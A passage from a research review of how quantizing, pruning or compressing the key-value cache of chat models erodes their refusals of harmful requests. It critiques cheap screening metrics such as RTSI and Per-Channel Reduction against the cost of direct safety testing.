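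The statistics also need correcting. Banterhearts reports a p-value of 0.98 for the neuron ratios and takes it to mean that the two groups don't differ. That figure matches a one-sided test of whether the hidden-danger checkpoints have higher ratios. They have lower ones (1.34 on average, compared with 1.50), and a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07. A two-sided test also gives about 0.07 for the length of the refusal direction, the one measure that Banterhearts calls significant, at 0.036. Since the comparison group contains only Qwen models, both differences may only show that Qwen models differ from the rest.

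The doubt about chat markers applies here too. If the script left them out, the probes tested these models without the formatting in which they learned to refuse.

### Pruning and damage to internal features

In an earlier study, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) concluded that quantization preserves safety because it preserves the refusal direction. They wanted to know why quantized models seemed safer than pruned ones. They compressed chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, then searched each compressed model for the layer and token position that gave the most effective refusal direction. The cosine similarity between this direction and the original was at least 0.99 in quantized models, but between 0.34 and 0.90 in models with half their weights pruned.

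Several of the audit's checkpoints are evidence against that conclusion, because they had cosines close to 0.99 and refused far less. Chhabra and Khalili didn't measure how often their own quantized models refused. They report attack success only for the pruned models and rely on earlier work, including that of Hong and colleagues, for the claim that quantized models are safer.

Even among the pruned models, the cosine is a poor measure of how much safety was lost. One version of Llama 2, pruned with a calibration sample of harmful requests and refusals, had a cosine of only 0.35 but complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16% for the original. A version pruned by weight size had almost the same cosine, 0.34, but complied with 60%.

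The low cosines may also come partly from the method. In four of the five pruned models, the best direction was at a different layer or token position from the original model's, so the cosine compared directions from two different places. In the fifth, the layer and token position were the same as the original's, and the cosine was the highest of the five.

Chhabra and Khalili show that the refusal direction still matters after pruning. When they slightly strengthened the original direction in one layer of the pruned models, most attacks succeeded less often, with relative drops of up to 41%, and accuracy on general tasks changed by at most 2 points. A weak refusal signal therefore seems to be part of what goes wrong in a pruned model.

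*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) covers a much wider range of internal signals. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that splits a model's internal vectors into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Duan applied the same autoencoder to Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding its weights, and compared each feature's activity on the same 500,000 tokens. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity before rounding and its activity after had a correlation above 0.9.

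At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.65%, but 18.7% of the active features fell below that threshold. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4% and only 51.3% of the active features stayed above the threshold, although the 6-bit model also beat the original on a second measure of perplexity. Most of the affected features were degraded rather than lost, and none had a correlation below 0.5 at either precision.

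This is good evidence that a model can change while its perplexity stays stable, but it isn't evidence about refusals, because Duan didn't count them or test whether any of the damaged features affect them. The result does support the geometric account's claim that weak signals suffer more from rounding. When Duan sorted the features by their peak activity, only 5% of the weakest quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the strongest quarter. Refusals would therefore be especially fragile in any model where the refusal signal is weak.

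Duan also found that quantization and pruning damage largely the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of damage scores. This seems to contradict the contrast Chhabra and Khalili found between the two methods, but they pruned half of the weights, while Duan pruned only 16% to 18%, to match the perplexity of the 6-bit models. Part of the contrast may therefore reflect how heavily they compressed each model, not the method they used. A fairer test would be to prune one copy of a chat model and quantize another to the same perplexity, then count the refusals from each.

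## Whether a cheap screen can decide which models need safety tests

Two papers from 2026 propose checks that, unlike BERTScore and perplexity, use a model's responses to harmful requests. Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) measures how much compression changes the wording of a model's refusals, and checkpoints with high scores then get a full safety test. Per-Channel Reduction, from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, predicts which repair will restore lost refusals in models with a compressed key-value cache.

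### The Refusal Template Stability Index

Chat models tend to refuse in set phrases such as "I can't assist with". In Kadadekar's audit, checkpoints that had lost many refusals also tended to word the remaining ones in more varied ways and at greater length. RTSI turns this pattern into a score based on four features. The last column gives the changes that Kadadekar published for the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B:

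| Feature | Definition | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-prefix share | Share of refusals that begin with the most common opening | −0.335 |
| Unique-prefix rate | Number of distinct openings divided by number of refusals | +0.405 |
| Normalized prefix entropy | How evenly the refusals spread over the openings, from 0 to 1 | +0.319 |
| Mean refusal length | Average number of tokens in a refusal | +67.89 |

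Suppose a model refuses ten requests. Eight refusals begin with "I can't assist with", and the other two each have a unique opening. The model's dominant-prefix share is 0.8, and its unique-prefix rate is 0.3 because it used three different openings in ten refusals.

The index is a weighted sum of the changes:

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \, \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the absolute change in feature $i$, scaled so that the smallest change among the audit's 45 compressed checkpoints is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight $w_i$ is proportional to the strength of the correlation between that feature and the loss of refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, a score of 0.40 or more means high risk, and anything in between means moderate risk.

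The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B scores 0.43, which is high. Banterhearts' correlations for 41 of the checkpoints imply a weight of about 0.32 for the unique-prefix rate. The largest rise in that feature on Banterhearts' list of the worst losses is 0.934, so a rise of 0.405 counts as about 0.43 and adds about 0.14 to the score. (This is our own reconstruction.)

### Ten out of ten on the audit's own data

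All ten of the audit's dangerous checkpoints (the nine hidden-danger ones and the near case) score at least 0.10. RTSI rates 23 of the 45 compressed checkpoints as low risk, so a team that trusted it would have skipped about half of the safety tests without missing any of the ten. Kadadekar compares it with screens that use a single measure and leave about as many checkpoints untested:

| Screen | Dangerous checkpoints caught | Rated low risk |
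|---|---|---|
| RTSI | 10 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Unique-prefix rate | 9 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Refusal rate | 8 of 10 | 22 of 45 |
| Dominant-prefix share | 7 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Prefix entropy | 6 of 10 | 23 of 45 |

BERTScore did far worse, but Kadadekar tuned RTSI on the same 45 checkpoints he used to test it. The cutoff also leaves little room for error. *Technical Report 163*, a follow-up from the Banterhearts project, lists a score of 0.1066 for Mistral 7B at Q2_K, so a cutoff of 0.11 would have missed it.

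Kadadekar also ran a leave-one-out test, which recalculates the weights and scales from 44 checkpoints and then scores the remaining one. The result was again ten out of ten, with 23 at low risk. But the test keeps the same features and cutoffs, and other versions of the same model stay in the calibration set. When the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B is left out, for instance, the AWQ version, whose loss of refusals is very similar, still helps to set the weights. *Technical Report 163* acknowledges this problem and proposes leaving out whole model families, but it doesn't include that test.

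The sample also includes only ten dangerous checkpoints. The 95% confidence interval for the share of these that RTSI catches starts at 0.72, so it could miss more than a quarter of them. A team that wants to skip tests needs to know how many of the checkpoints rated low-risk are dangerous. None of the 23 in this sample were, but the true share could still be up to about 12%. It could be even higher because that estimate assumes the checkpoints are independent, and they are versions of the same six models.

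One of the 23 is the borderline case, Llama 3.2 3B at Q4_K_M. If it counts as dangerous, RTSI caught ten of 11.

A much simpler rule does about as well on this data. A team that tests only the AWQ and GPTQ files and the GGUF files at Q3_K_S or below catches all ten dangerous checkpoints and skips 22 tests, one fewer than with RTSI. It needs no model responses to choose which files to test. We chose this rule with hindsight, and it might fail elsewhere, since von Rad and colleagues found much smaller losses with AWQ and GPTQ. But if the file format alone predicts danger this well, the audit can't show that the wording of refusals adds anything.

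The baselines used different software from the AWQ and GPTQ files, which could also have changed how the models phrased their refusals. Kadadekar warns that anyone using RTSI with other software has to recalibrate it first.

### Counting refusals in the same responses

To calculate RTSI, a team has to collect responses to harmful requests (Kadadekar gives 100 per checkpoint) and pick out the refusals, so it could just count the refusals instead.

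In Kadadekar's comparison, the refusal rate identified only eight of the ten dangerous checkpoints, even though a fall in refusals is part of the definition of a dangerous checkpoint, probably because the prompts differed. The definition uses all 220 harmful requests, including jailbreaks, but the refusal changes in the RTSI data appear to cover only the 100 direct requests from AdvBench. On those 100, AWQ raised Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by 15 points and GPTQ raised it by 9, but on the full set each lowered it by over 20 points.

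These two checkpoints are the best evidence for RTSI. They would have seemed safer if judged by the number of direct requests they refused, but their refusals had changed enough to give them RTSI scores of 0.13 and 0.20. However, the Q3_K_S version of the same model also scores 0.13, and its refusal rate rose on both sets of prompts. RTSI doesn't account for the direction of each change, so it can't distinguish these cases.

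Counting refusals on all 220 prompts would have caught all ten by definition. Flagging every fall of at least 10 points would have selected 17 checkpoints, compared with 22 for RTSI.

RTSI also depends partly on the number of refusals. The unique-prefix rate divides by that number, so it can rise when refusals disappear even if their wording stays the same. Phi-2 seems to be an extreme case. Its AdvBench refusal rate fell from about 91% before compression to about 1% with GPTQ, while its dominant-prefix share rose by 0.055 and its unique-prefix rate by 0.934. These changes would result if the original model had refused 91 times with six different openings, using one of them 86 times, and the GPTQ version had refused once. A single refusal always has a unique-prefix rate of 1, so one response may have set the top of the scale for this feature, which affects every other checkpoint's score.

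If a model never refuses, RTSI has no refusal wording to measure. Kadadekar tried it on two unrelated models' public responses to a role-play jailbreak. Llama 2 7B refused 79 of 100 requests and Vicuna 13B refused none, yet the formula gave a score of 0, the lowest possible risk. Kadadekar rightly treats this as missing data, since Vicuna isn't a compressed version of Llama. But a compressed model that no longer refused anything would cause the same problem, so a team would still need to check the refusal count.

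*Technical Report 163* tests another use of RTSI, in which a team replaces high-scoring checkpoints with their baselines. Replacing the nine that score at least 0.40 would recover 76% of the refusals lost on AdvBench across the audit. We calculate that replacing the nine with the largest measured losses would recover 83%, and a team could identify those by counting refusals in the responses it already had. The nine chosen by RTSI score include two versions of Qwen2.5 7B that lost only 4 and 2 points on these prompts. Both have slightly higher RTSI scores than the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 59 points.

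### Per-Channel Reduction

Per-Channel Reduction is a way to choose a repair for a compressed cache. It compares one shared scale for all the keys or values in a layer ("per-tensor") with a separate scale for each dimension, or channel ("per-channel"). The ratio measures how many lost refusals come back with separate scales:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate, per-channel}}{\text{flip rate, per-tensor}}$$

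The flip rate is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. If a shared scale flips 10 of 20 refusals and separate scales flip 2, separate scales reduce the flip rate by 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 80%.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Compress the cache of one layer at a time and measure the flip rate on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the highest rate is the critical layer.
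2. Count the layers with flip rates above 10% and above 20%. Four or more above 20% suggest that the damage is spread out.
3. Calculate the ratio at the critical layer. This takes 20 prompts, or 50 for models where flips are rare.
4. Choose a repair. Below 30%, keep the critical layers at 16 bits. From 30% to 70%, keep the worst layer at 16 bits and give each group of 64 channels its own scale in the rest. Above 70%, use the group scales alone if few layers are affected, or both repairs if many are.

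Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report that the chosen repair reduced flips in all nine of their main models. These are six of them, tested on AdvBench:

| Model and cache | Ratio | Layers above 10% | Repair | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 54.5% | 8 of 28 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% to 1.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | 55.6% | 9 of 32 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% to 6.9% |
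| Yi-1.5 9B, 3-bit | 50.0% | 33 of 48 | Group scales | 19.9% to 5.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3-bit | 87.5% | 5 of 30 | Group scales | 51.6% to 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 76.9% | 12 of 32 | Group scales | 15.2% to 7.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 4-bit | 88.9% | 19 of 32 | Group scales | 10.2% to 4.2% |

They also tried the procedure on OLMo 2 7B, from a model family they hadn't used to develop it. The ratio was 100%, and group scales recovered 97.2% of the lost refusals. On four models they compared the chosen repair with the alternatives, and it worked best each time.

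The repairs in the table, however, don't always follow from the four steps. The first three models have ratios between 30% and 70%, so each should have received both repairs, but Qwen and Phi got only the 16-bit layers and Yi got only the group scales. The ratio alone didn't determine the choice, which weakens the claim that it predicts the right repair.

The same repair can also fail under harsher conditions. In a separate test where 60.5% of Mistral's refusals flipped, group scales restored none of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a ratio of exactly 70%, group scales raised the flip rate by 46%. A team would still have to test refusals after the repair.

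Per-Channel Reduction takes a direct count of lost refusals as its input, so it isn't a quality proxy. It also takes too much computation to be a quick way to decide whether a model needs a safety test. With 50 prompts for each of Qwen's 28 layers, the first step alone requires 1,400 responses, far more than a direct test of the finished model. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou put the whole procedure at about 35 minutes of GPU time per model, which is reasonable for a repair. They tested it only on compressed caches, so it may not work for compressed weights. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (2026) gives a similar account, but it isn't independent confirmation because it is also by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou and is also based on eleven models in the same size range.

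### The cost of a direct test

The number of prompts in a direct test depends on how small a loss the team wants to detect. Let $p_1$ be the baseline's refusal rate and $p_2$ the checkpoint's. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

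prompts. By our arithmetic, that gives:

| Fall in refusal rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 60 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |

The formula treats the two sets of responses as independent. If both versions answer the same prompts, the team can compare them prompt by prompt and usually needs fewer prompts. For example, if 12% of prompts change from refusal to compliance and 2% change the other way, about 110 prompts are enough to detect the 10-point fall in the refusal rate. The team also needs to test the baseline only once, however many compressed versions it has.

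Kadadekar tested each checkpoint with 468 safety prompts, including some on truthfulness and bias. At the audit's average speed, generating the responses takes about 20 minutes of GPU time, and labelling them with the judge model takes another 20. Kadadekar rented a GPU for the 7B models at $0.77 an hour, so testing one checkpoint would cost about 50 cents.

Safety testing 14 versions of one model would take a little over nine hours. If RTSI cleared half of them, the team would save about four hours, or roughly $3. That is a weak reason to risk releasing a checkpoint that no longer refuses harmful requests. These figures are for models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and larger models would cost more to test.

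### Work that a screen can still save

A screen is more useful before expensive tests, such as automated searches for new jailbreaks or long conversations. A short direct test is a good first step. With 60 prompts, a team has a good chance of spotting a fall from 90% to 70%, and it can discard checkpoints that show one before running the full tests. Checkpoints that pass the short test would still need the full ones.

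The short test should include jailbreaks as well as direct requests. On direct requests alone, the AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B looks safer than the original, but it refused 65 fewer of the 120 jailbreak prompts. That count assumes the AdvBench figures and the overall figures come from the same responses.

RTSI might also help a publisher decide how far to compress a model. At Q3_K_S, Qwen2.5 1.5B had lost only 1 point on AdvBench, but its RTSI score was already 0.38. At Q2_K, the next level down, it had lost 56 points. Llama 3.2 1B shows a similar pattern, but Mistral 7B doesn't. Mistral's RTSI score fell from 0.22 to 0.11 between the same two levels, while its AdvBench loss grew from 7 to 17 points.

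Banterhearts suggests tracking the wording of refusals while a model is in use, as an early warning. This would save work because users would supply the requests instead of a test set. But Banterhearts compared different compressed files, not one model over time, so its data don't show that wording changes before refusals disappear. The wording could also change because users ask different things, even if the model stays the same.
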